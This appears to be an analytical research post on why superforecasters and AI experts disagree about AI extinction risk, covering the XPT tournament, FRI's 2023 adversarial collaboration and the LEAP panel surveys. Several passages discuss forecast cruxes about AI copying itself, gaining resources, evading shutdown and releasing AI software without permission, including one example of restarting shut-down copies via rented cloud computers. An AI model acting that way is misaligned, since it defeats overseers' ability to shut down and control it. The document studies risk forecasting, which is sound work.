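Dropout can also make opinions look more settled than they were. If the 19% applies to the 89 superforecasters in the published results, about 17 of them left early, yet 88 have a final forecast for AI extinction. Some of those forecasts would then have been made before the forecaster left, so nothing the experts wrote afterwards could have changed them.

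One reader of the results guessed that dropout had changed what kind of expert remained. Spending months on a forecasting contest was normal for a superforecaster but odd for a scientist, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. That might help explain why the experts' forecasts were high, but not why they moved so little, since open-minded people should be easier to persuade.

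One participant said that effort had faded by the time the groups met, and that FRI had dropped the first team stage's requirement to post. But this person thought other causes mattered more, and wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Another participant often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the subject by then. This person had about a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous and identified only by usernames, and their notes often seemed hasty.

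Damien Laird, who also took part, had often changed his mind in conversation but could not remember ever doing so in a written comment thread. Throughout the tournament he wanted to set up calls to explore people's assumptions.

One participant who quit early had worked hard on the first round of forecasts, then lost interest when nobody on the team started a discussion. A biology expert could not fully explain a high forecast because FRI restricted discussion of dangerous ideas. On the AI questions, the same expert followed everyone else's forecasts, so some of the changes in the experts' forecasts may have had little to do with persuasion.

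These are the memories of a few people who chose to comment, but they fit McCluskey's complaint that participants had too many questions to discuss. If poor discussion kept the groups apart, a longer and better organised conversation about AI alone should bring them closer, and FRI could test this.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes FRI's attempt to hold that conversation in April and May 2023. The full report came out in March 2024, and a journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what divides them and what evidence would change their minds.

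FRI chose 11 sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. FRI expected each of them to put the risk above 10%, and found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Several of these participants had strong public forecasting records on short-run questions.

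The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. FRI gave the sceptics essays on AI risk and arranged three sessions where they could question specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side. The pair had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Moderators led most of the calls and stepped in on the online forum when the tone became hostile.

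The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse that began before 2100 and lasted at least a million years. A collapse counted if the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, roughly 1% of its size in 2022, or if the population stayed below one million.

The 2023 question covered more outcomes than the XPT's definition of extinction, which required the population to fall below 5,000. But it was much narrower than the XPT's "catastrophe", which required only a tenth of humanity to die. The 2023 forecasts are not directly comparable with the XPT's 0.38% and 3%, both because the definitions differ and because FRI picked the 2023 participants for their disagreement.

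| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians fell from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of these three cut a forecast from 60% to 30%. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, a fifth now expected some AI takeovers to stop short of catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason. News from outside the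 project may have narrowed the gap more than eight weeks of argument did.

FRI then considered four possible reasons for the disagreement: poor engagement, different expectations for the years to 2030, different expectations for the longer term, and different worldviews.

### Whether they understood each other

At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The two sides gave similar answers. Concerned participants knew that sceptics thought extinction would take many unlikely steps, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk was mostly theoretical. Sceptics knew that the other side thought controlling AI was an unsolved technical problem and that competition would make companies careless. One sceptic, apparently writing from the concerned side's point of view, complained of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

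Sceptics often named caution as one of the best arguments for concern, since a very dangerous outcome deserves attention even if it is unlikely. The concerned participants mentioned this argument much less, probably because they did not think the outcome was unlikely.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against poor engagement as an explanation in one part of their report and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right for the project as a whole, because FRI judged the summaries itself, and someone can list an opponent's arguments without understanding why the opponent finds them convincing. Three of the 11 concerned participants were also dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and some people on both sides thought their opponents had misunderstood them.

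The evidence is stronger against Scott Alexander's suggestion that many XPT participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction and needed more time to absorb them. The sceptics in 2023 had about 80 hours, a reading list and access to specialists, and their median forecast rose by 0.02 percentage points. Unfamiliarity can't have been the main reason these sceptics' forecasts were low, although FRI chose people with firm views, and undecided people might have moved further.

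### What would change each person's mind

The two sides may have disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, learning what did happen should bring their views closer. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI gave participants 33 of these as quick questions, at about ten minutes each, and four as longer questions, at about an hour each.

For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down, and she would raise her forecast to 28% if it did. Her two possible later forecasts must average out to her present one, so if it does not happen she should lower her forecast to

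(20% − 35% × 28%) / 65% ≈ 15.7%

FRI's first measure, the value of information, is the amount of uncertainty that a person expects an answer to remove. A standard measure of the uncertainty in a probability p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest at 50%. Using logarithms to base 10, the value of the question to Alice is

H(20%) − [0.35 × H(28%) + 0.65 × H(15.7%)] = 0.2173 − 0.2128 = 0.0045

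This matches the score Rosenberg and colleagues give for the same example. If a perfect oracle told Alice whether the catastrophe would happen, it would remove all 0.2173 of her uncertainty, so the question is worth about 2% as much as the oracle. FRI often reports this percentage because raw scores are hard to compare when someone who is 99.9% sure has very little uncertainty to remove.

A question worth 2% was among the best FRI found for the concerned group. The table gives the median percentage for several questions about events by 2030. Alignment researchers study how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

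| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Will the median XPT superforecaster put AI extinction at 5% or more? | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Will evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown? | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Will top superforecasters be over 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100? | 0.45% | 0% |
| Will at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates? | 0% | 2.43% |
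| Will two major powers be officially at war for at least a year? | 0% | 2.04% |
| Will AI solve novel mathematics problems? | 0% | 0.29% |
| Will the US economy grow by at least 4% a year on average? | 0% | 0% |

Some subjects that people often argue about, such as short-run economic growth and government testing of AI systems, would not have changed the risk forecast of the median person on either side. AI progress in mathematics would have changed it very little, so AI's successes in mathematics since then are unlikely to have brought the two groups together.

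Questions were more informative when they suited the individual. The median sceptic's best question was worth 9.5% of perfect knowledge, and the median concerned participant's was worth 5.3%. But the best question differed from person to person, which makes these questions less useful for settling an argument.

### What would bring two people together

The second measure, the value of discrimination, is the amount by which two people expect an answer to reduce their disagreement. It can be negative, because some answers would drive them further apart. FRI measures disagreement by asking how much each person would gain in accuracy by adopting the other's forecast, if the other were right. Adding the two gains for forecasts p and q gives

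D = (p − q) × [ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))]

The strongest shared crux was whether evaluators will conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI can do three things: plan how to copy itself without help, gain resources, and evade shutdown outside a controlled setting. The evaluators would be METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar project.

FRI works through the question with a typical pair, a sceptic and a concerned participant, given the aliases Blake and Yael. The last column shows the result of applying the formula above to their forecasts.

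| Situation | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | Disagreement, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.13 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 1.60 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.92 |

Blake gave "yes" a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. FRI combines these with the geometric mean of the odds, which comes to about 22.2%. The disagreement they should expect afterwards is

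0.222 × 1.60 + 0.778 × 0.92 ≈ 1.07

That is about 5% lower than 1.13. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 5.35% and seem to have applied that percentage to the gap itself, which they say should narrow from 22.7 points to 21.5. Averaging the two gaps directly, with the same weights, gives 21.7. Either way, the most promising question they found would leave about 95% of this pair's disagreement in place.

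A "yes" would push Yael and Blake further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react. They expect to end up closer only because "no" is more likely, and years without these abilities would reassure Yael, whose view would move towards Blake's.

Other sceptics would react more strongly. The median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1% after a "yes", but the same person saw only a 1% chance of a "yes". Some concerned participants would even find a "yes" reassuring, since it would show that evaluators could catch dangerous abilities in time. Even so, the question was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The next best, whether AI would write and release better AI software without permission, came first for only seven pairs.

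In late 2026 the question is still four years from its deadline. Nobody can answer "no" before then, and most of the expected narrowing of the disagreement depends on a "no". People could also dispute a "yes". One reader of the results wondered whether an AI would count as evading shutdown if it rented computers from several cloud companies and restarted any copy that someone turned off, or whether it would have to break into secure computing centres, which is far harder.

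The question that would divide people most is whether the alignment researchers halve their risk estimates. A concerned participant with the alias Riley would lower their own estimate from 30% to 15% if the researchers did, and raise it to about 34% if they did not. A sceptic with the alias Claire would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so both expected their own estimates to end up further apart.

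These calculations rely on people predicting their own reactions to hypothetical events, and the project gives reasons to doubt that they can. FRI asked twice about AI causing two disasters with rising death tolls by 2030. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question, their median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37%. When they spent about an hour, it was 17%, which was lower than their forecast without the disasters. The group also expected new AI policies to change its forecasts little, yet three members lowered theirs during the project because of politics.

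FRI found that none of the questions it tried would, on its own, settle most of the argument by 2030. But it did not ask how people would react if several surprising things happened together. A run of alarming events might move sceptics much further than any one of them, so the events of the next few years could together still settle most of the argument.

### Near agreement over a thousand years

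The groups were closer on the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when FRI asked by what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

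The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. A few important tasks might still need people for a long time, as has happened with driving. Machines might also take much longer to master physical work than thinking, and people might decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic put the chance that powerful AI would be developed but not widely used by 2100 at about 20%, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

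FRI also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The last row is the source of FRI's finding that the sceptics saw a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years and the concerned group a 40% chance. The columns do not add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.

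The two sides disagreed about what kind of harm AI might cause, as well as when. For the period before 2100, the concerned group's medians for three routes to extinction add up to 15.5%, over two fifths of its 35% total for severe harm. The sceptics' medians for the same routes add up to 0.06%, less than a hundredth of their 7.6% total. Adding medians is a rough method, but the difference is very large. When sceptics imagined severe harm this century, they were mostly thinking of something that people survive. They gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would make life much worse, compared with the concerned group's 2%.

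The choice of outcome can also affect forecasts within one side. A reader who otherwise shared the concerned group's forecasts thought extinction was about a fifth as likely as some kind of extremely bad outcome. But the two groups also disagreed about outcomes milder than extinction. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

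Agreeing about future economic growth would not settle the disagreement over AI risk either. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%, and every concerned forecast was higher than every sceptic's. But across both groups, ten people thought such growth would be a sign of more danger, eight thought it would be a sign of less, and four thought it would make no difference. Those who found it reassuring reasoned that an AI able to enrich the whole world would have to be one that people could control.

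The survey supports the idea that long-term expectations divide the two sides, including their expectations about what goals an advanced AI would have. It is weaker evidence that the sides agree more than they appear to, because nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, and two people who both put the risk at "about a third" may be worried about different things.

### Two ideas of what normally happens

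Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed differences between the groups that had little to do with AI. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and expected large changes to take time. Concerned participants thought AI was so unusual that past rates of change were a poor guide. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that humans would soon die out after hundreds of thousands of years, as sceptics thought, or that people would stay safe alongside something more intelligent than themselves, as the concerned group thought.

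A concerned participant with the alias Teshi explained how this could produce such different numbers. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities. Concerned people list the things that must go right for humanity to survive and multiply those. If each list has four items and each item has a 50% chance, both products are about 6%. The sceptic then puts the risk of extinction at 6% and the concerned person puts it at 94%. They are equally unsure about each step and differ only in what they expect to happen by default.

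The two sides also trusted different people. The concerned group saw a change of mind among alignment researchers by 2030 as one of the most useful things it could learn, but the median sceptic expected to learn nothing from it. A change of mind among superforecasters mattered most to sceptics and somewhat to the concerned group. Participants probably assumed that people they respected would change their minds only after learning something important, and did not plan to copy them.

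The persistent disagreement fits the idea that the two groups had different worldviews, but FRI did not design the project to test that idea. The sceptics spent more time on each question and met their deadlines more often, so they may have been more conscientious. Some early readers of the report guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. FRI did not measure either trait, and a difference in personality would not show which group had the better view of AI.

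### Confirming evidence or different starting points

In their 2025 journal article on the XPT, Karger and colleagues think the lack of movement is less puzzling if people have limited time and attention and look for evidence that supports their existing view than if they methodically weigh faint clues about the future. People may be especially likely to look for supporting evidence when there is little risk that accurate feedback will soon embarrass them. A forecaster has much more reason to look for facts on the other side when the result is due next month than when the forecast is about 2100.

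They cite two findings as support. The strongest believers in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts only for the distant future, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. People who mostly notice evidence for their own view would tend to make that overestimate, since they would expect others to find the same evidence convincing.

The rival explanation concerns priors, the probabilities people give to something before seeing the evidence under discussion. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises a relevant theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. If perfectly rational people have identical priors, and each one's current probability and rationality are common knowledge among them, their current probabilities must be the same. People who keep disagreeing must therefore fail at least one of these conditions.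 They may be irrational, doubt each other's honesty or rationality, or have started from different priors. The paper notes that identical priors are a particularly doubtful assumption in practice.

People with different priors can reach different forecasts even when they agree completely about the evidence. If both groups in the 2023 project saw evidence that multiplied their odds by ten, the gap between their final medians would more than triple, to about 70 percentage points, although neither side had made a mistake. Only evidence far stronger than an exchange of familiar arguments would bring their forecasts close together. If it multiplied their odds by 10,000, the sceptics would reach about 92% and the concerned group would be close to 100%.

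This account explains the lack of movement at least as well as the psychological account does. It can also explain the first finding, because someone who thinks today's AI is too weak to do much harm would make ordinary short-run forecasts anyway.

The second finding is harder to explain by different priors about AI, because they give no one a reason to misjudge what other forecasters think, and rational people should have learned what the others thought during months of discussion. However, many people assume that others think as they do, even on subjects where they have no view to defend. Both findings also concern the people most worried about AI. If remote feedback lets people look only for confirming evidence, the superforecasters should have done so too, but the findings do not show whether they did.

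The 2023 project counts against the simplest version of the rival account. If the two sides had differed only in their starting probabilities, they would have agreed about how strongly each new fact should move them. But judging by the forecasts in the table, Yael thought a "yes" from the evaluators would be about 1.5 times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it was not, while Blake's ratio was only 1.1. The account therefore also needs the two sides to have different assumptions about what counts as a warning and whose judgment to trust. Such assumptions can be reasonable, but with enough of them the account could explain almost any disagreement, which makes it hard to test.

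Experience from other fields suggests that slow feedback is not the only reason people keep disagreeing. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scholars were asked whether an adversarial collaboration had changed anyone's beliefs, about 34% reported some change, about 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. The scholars who had run studies together and seen the results more often described learning when each theory held than giving up their own.

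A fairer test would ask the same people to forecast events next year and events decades away, with equally good discussion of both. If people seek confirming evidence because feedback is remote, they should converge more on next year's events. If they simply have different priors, their disagreement should depend on how much evidence they share, not on how soon anyone will score their forecasts. The XPT asked both kinds of question, but too few people answered the same short-run questions both early and late for FRI to make the comparison.

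## Whether the two groups have moved closer since 2022

The superforecasters and the AI experts were still far apart after debating each other, but events since 2022 might have done more to bring them together. The best test would be to ask the XPT's participants the same questions again. The closest thing to that is LEAP, a repeated survey that FRI began in June 2025, although most of its members and many of its questions are new.

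LEAP provides good evidence that both groups now expect more from AI, weaker evidence that the gap between them has narrowed, and almost no evidence about extinction. Higher expectations in both groups don't imply a narrower gap, and the groups could agree about how much AI will change the world while still disagreeing about whether it will kill everyone.

### Who is on the panel

FRI surveys the panel about once a month, calls each survey a wave, and plans to continue through 2028. It chose experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. FRI also surveys 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members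 of the public.

LEAP's superforecasters resemble those in the XPT. They earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in a year of the IARPA contest, or by doing very well on Good Judgment's public forecasting site. LEAP's experts differ more from the XPT's. The XPT had 32 AI specialists, and its full group of experts overlapped heavily with the effective altruism community, whereas 55% of LEAP's experts are economists or policy specialists. If LEAP's experts give lower estimates of risk than the XPT's did, that may only be because FRI asked different people.

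FRI can follow the same people over time within LEAP. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that this may help separate real changes of mind from noise and show which experts respond best to new evidence.

The two groups mostly agreed from the start. Tetlock and Karger report that in the first three waves, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the same pattern in Wave 4, at the end of 2025. For example, experts expected the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, while superforecasters expected 86, but the difference was not statistically significant.

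This is less of a reconciliation than it seems, because the XPT's two groups also gave similar median forecasts for AI test scores in 2030 but still differed by a factor of eight on extinction.

### Higher expectations of AI's impact

In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, FRI for the first time repeated a question from the first wave. Panellists forecast how AI's impact on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, using a ten-level scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8 (century), agriculture at level 9 (millennium), and the rise of humans at level 10 (epoch).

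The table comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), and covers people who answered both times. Each person gave each level a percentage, adding up to 100%, and FRI calculated the average level their answers implied.

| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
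| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
| Experts minus superforecasters | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |

Both groups raised their forecasts, and because the superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much, the gap between them halved. In 2025, the largest share of superforecasters (38%) thought level 7 was the most likely outcome. By spring 2026, the largest share (43%) chose level 8. Among experts, the share who thought level 8 was most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The experts now give AI a 70% chance of reaching at least level 8, and the superforecasters about 66%.

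Individual answers varied more than these averages. FRI reports that 15% of participants moved up by more than one level, 11% moved down by more than one, and the rest stayed within one level. If those percentages refer to the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, about 40 people made large upward revisions and 29 made large downward ones. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in five. A third round would help show whether the rise is real.

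Silver's scale also measures the size of AI's effects, whether good or bad. Superforecasters had raised their expectations more than experts had, and they were also more optimistic. When FRI asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 69.8% of superforecasters expected it to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts.

### When the panel expects AGI

FRI also asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as an AI system on commercial sale that meets two conditions:

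- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median was 80% in both groups. Assuming it does happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

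Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance of an earlier date gives an overall chance of roughly 40%, by 2050 for the experts and by 2047 for the superforecasters. In the XPT, the superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050, and the AI experts gave 46%. On these figures, the superforecasters have roughly doubled their estimate and caught up with the experts, whose estimate has hardly changed. But the XPT question depended on a philosopher's opinion, while the later one depends on a panel's vote on a strict definition. Only five AI experts answered in 2022, too, so I trust the direction of the superforecasters' change more than its size.

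On one measure of AI's abilities, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. The median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert expected this by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037.

### The dispute over the progress scenarios

LEAP's AGI question is about what the panel will say, and an earlier question with a similar feature had already caused problems. In the first wave, FRI described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The moderate scenario lies between them. FRI then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality.

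The experts in Tetlock and Karger's paper predicted what share of a vote each scenario would get, but the paper's original text reported these shares as probabilities. It said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that progress would level off near its current state. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the error, and another member, titotal, explained why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

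Suppose Maya thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

She believes the chance of rapid progress is 23%, but her best answer is 35% because FRI scores this question by squared error. If FRI scored it by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%. Few people would work this out partway through a long survey. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so nobody can be sure what the 23% measures.

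In late 2025, FRI corrected the paper and its announcement to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. It also defended the design, arguing that a question about the panel's verdict can be scored even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. titotal accepted that some questions need to be scoreable but wanted FRI to ask directly for a probability as well. Karger replied that each of the paper's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, which titotal thought was fair.

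The mistake does not affect the impact ratings, but it is a reason for some care with the AGI forecasts. FRI did ask for a probability there, but someone who distrusts the panel's judgment could give a figure well above or below the probability they themselves assign to AGI.

Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was ambitious, since it included household robots able to make coffee and load a dishwasher. A panellist who expected less progress could only choose "slow" as the closest match. FRI has since asked about risk under the assumption of slow or rapid progress, so even its forecasts for a slow world assume some AI progress.

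### Forecasts of harm

Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included the question closest to the XPT's. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, meaning that over a tenth of the world's people die within five years, which is almost the same threshold as the XPT's. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' forecasts for slow and rapid progress, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their forecasts with no assumption about the pace of progress.

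| Median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2050 and 2100, the LEAP experts' medians are less than half those of the XPT's AI experts. On a ratio scale, they are almost exactly midway between the medians of the XPT's two groups. The lower medians don't show that AI experts have become less worried, since LEAP's broader panel may contain fewer people who took up the subject because it frightened them. That would support the suspicion that selection raised the XPT experts' forecasts. LEAP's median for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is also lower, at 10%, compared with 20% among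 all the XPT's experts.

In the last two rows of the table, LEAP's experts put the risk about five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, for both 2050 and 2100. That is nearly as large as the gap between the XPT's two groups. In the survey after the XPT, differences over timing had seemed to explain only a small part of the disagreement. But "rapid" here means that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. This is an assumption about how powerful AI becomes as well as when it arrives, and in 2022 nobody had asked the two groups to make the same assumption.

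FRI's summary of Wave 9 gives the experts' median catastrophe estimates but not the superforecasters'. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* cites a superforecaster figure of 0.88% by 2050 from a recent FRI survey. If that survey was Wave 9, the experts' estimate is now 2.3 times the superforecasters', down from almost 7 times in the XPT. Nearly all of the narrowing would come from the drop in the experts' estimate, because the superforecasters would have moved only from 0.73% to 0.88%, even though they now expect much more from AI.

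The superforecasters were more worried than the experts about smaller disasters. FRI asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, both superforecasters and experts saw a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

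The XPT had no comparable question. Its threshold for a catastrophe was about 800 million deaths, compared with 50 in LEAP's question. Forecasters can expect the smaller disaster and still doubt the larger one, and some wrote that early disasters would lead governments to impose protections in time to prevent larger ones.

Wave 9 also covered harms other than deaths. If progress is rapid, the experts saw a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. They expected Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025.

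FRI has also started asking AI models for forecasts. On 10 September 2026, the median forecast of four leading models was a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. These figures are very close to those of the XPT's AI experts, but they only weakly support the experts' forecasts, because the models may well have been trained on the XPT's results and their individual answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

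### No new answer on extinction

FRI reported no forecasts of human extinction from Wave 9, and Wave 10, in June and July, was about AI's benefits. LEAP therefore has no newer extinction forecasts to compare with the 0.38% and 3% from 2022, and agreement about AGI or lesser harms does not show agreement about extinction. The median sceptic in FRI's 2023 project expected AI to outperform people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but still put the risk of an existential catastrophe at about 0.1%.

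Wave 10 contains a hint that the groups still differ over what powerful AI would do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the experts expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. Superforecasters also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but the difference was smaller. They seem to expect a given advance in AI to do less good and less harm than the experts do, though one question about disease is weak evidence for that.

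### Whether the superforecasters changed their minds in time

According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics in the 2023 project were mainly superforecasters, and they had said that they would raise their estimates if AI demonstrated certain abilities. LEAP's impact ratings are consistent with this, since the superforecasters revised their expectations more than anyone else after nine months of rapid AI progress.

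De Neufville, for example, had doubts about AI forecasters, partly because language models seemed poor at producing new insights near the frontier of human knowledge. De Neufville dropped that objection once the models were solving important open problems in mathematics.

Some superforecasters may have moved towards the experts because they saw the experts' higher ratings in FRI's first results, published in November 2025. If superforecasters were copying the experts, they should stop at the experts' level the next time FRI asks, but if they were responding to AI's progress, they could overtake them. Their earlier date for eight-hour software tasks slightly favours AI's progress as the explanation.

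Even so, they have tended to catch up with events more than anticipate them. In Wave 8, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage 3.5-hour software tasks by the end of 2026, and METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. By October, Todd thought a forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on track. AI may therefore reach the eight-hour mark well before 2028.

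This lateness matters less if AI's dangers grow gradually. If accidents kill dozens of people long before anything could kill millions, forecasters who respond promptly to evidence will raise the alarm while there is still time to act. Governments may also respond. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after Wave 9 closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count as such a restriction because the models had already been released.

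But if an AI system went from harmless to dangerous within a few months, a forecaster who waited to see the dangerous ability demonstrated would give almost no warning to a government that needs two years to pass a law. The more worried participants in the XPT feared such a sudden change, and forecasters' record of catching up with gradual progress is little reassurance against it.
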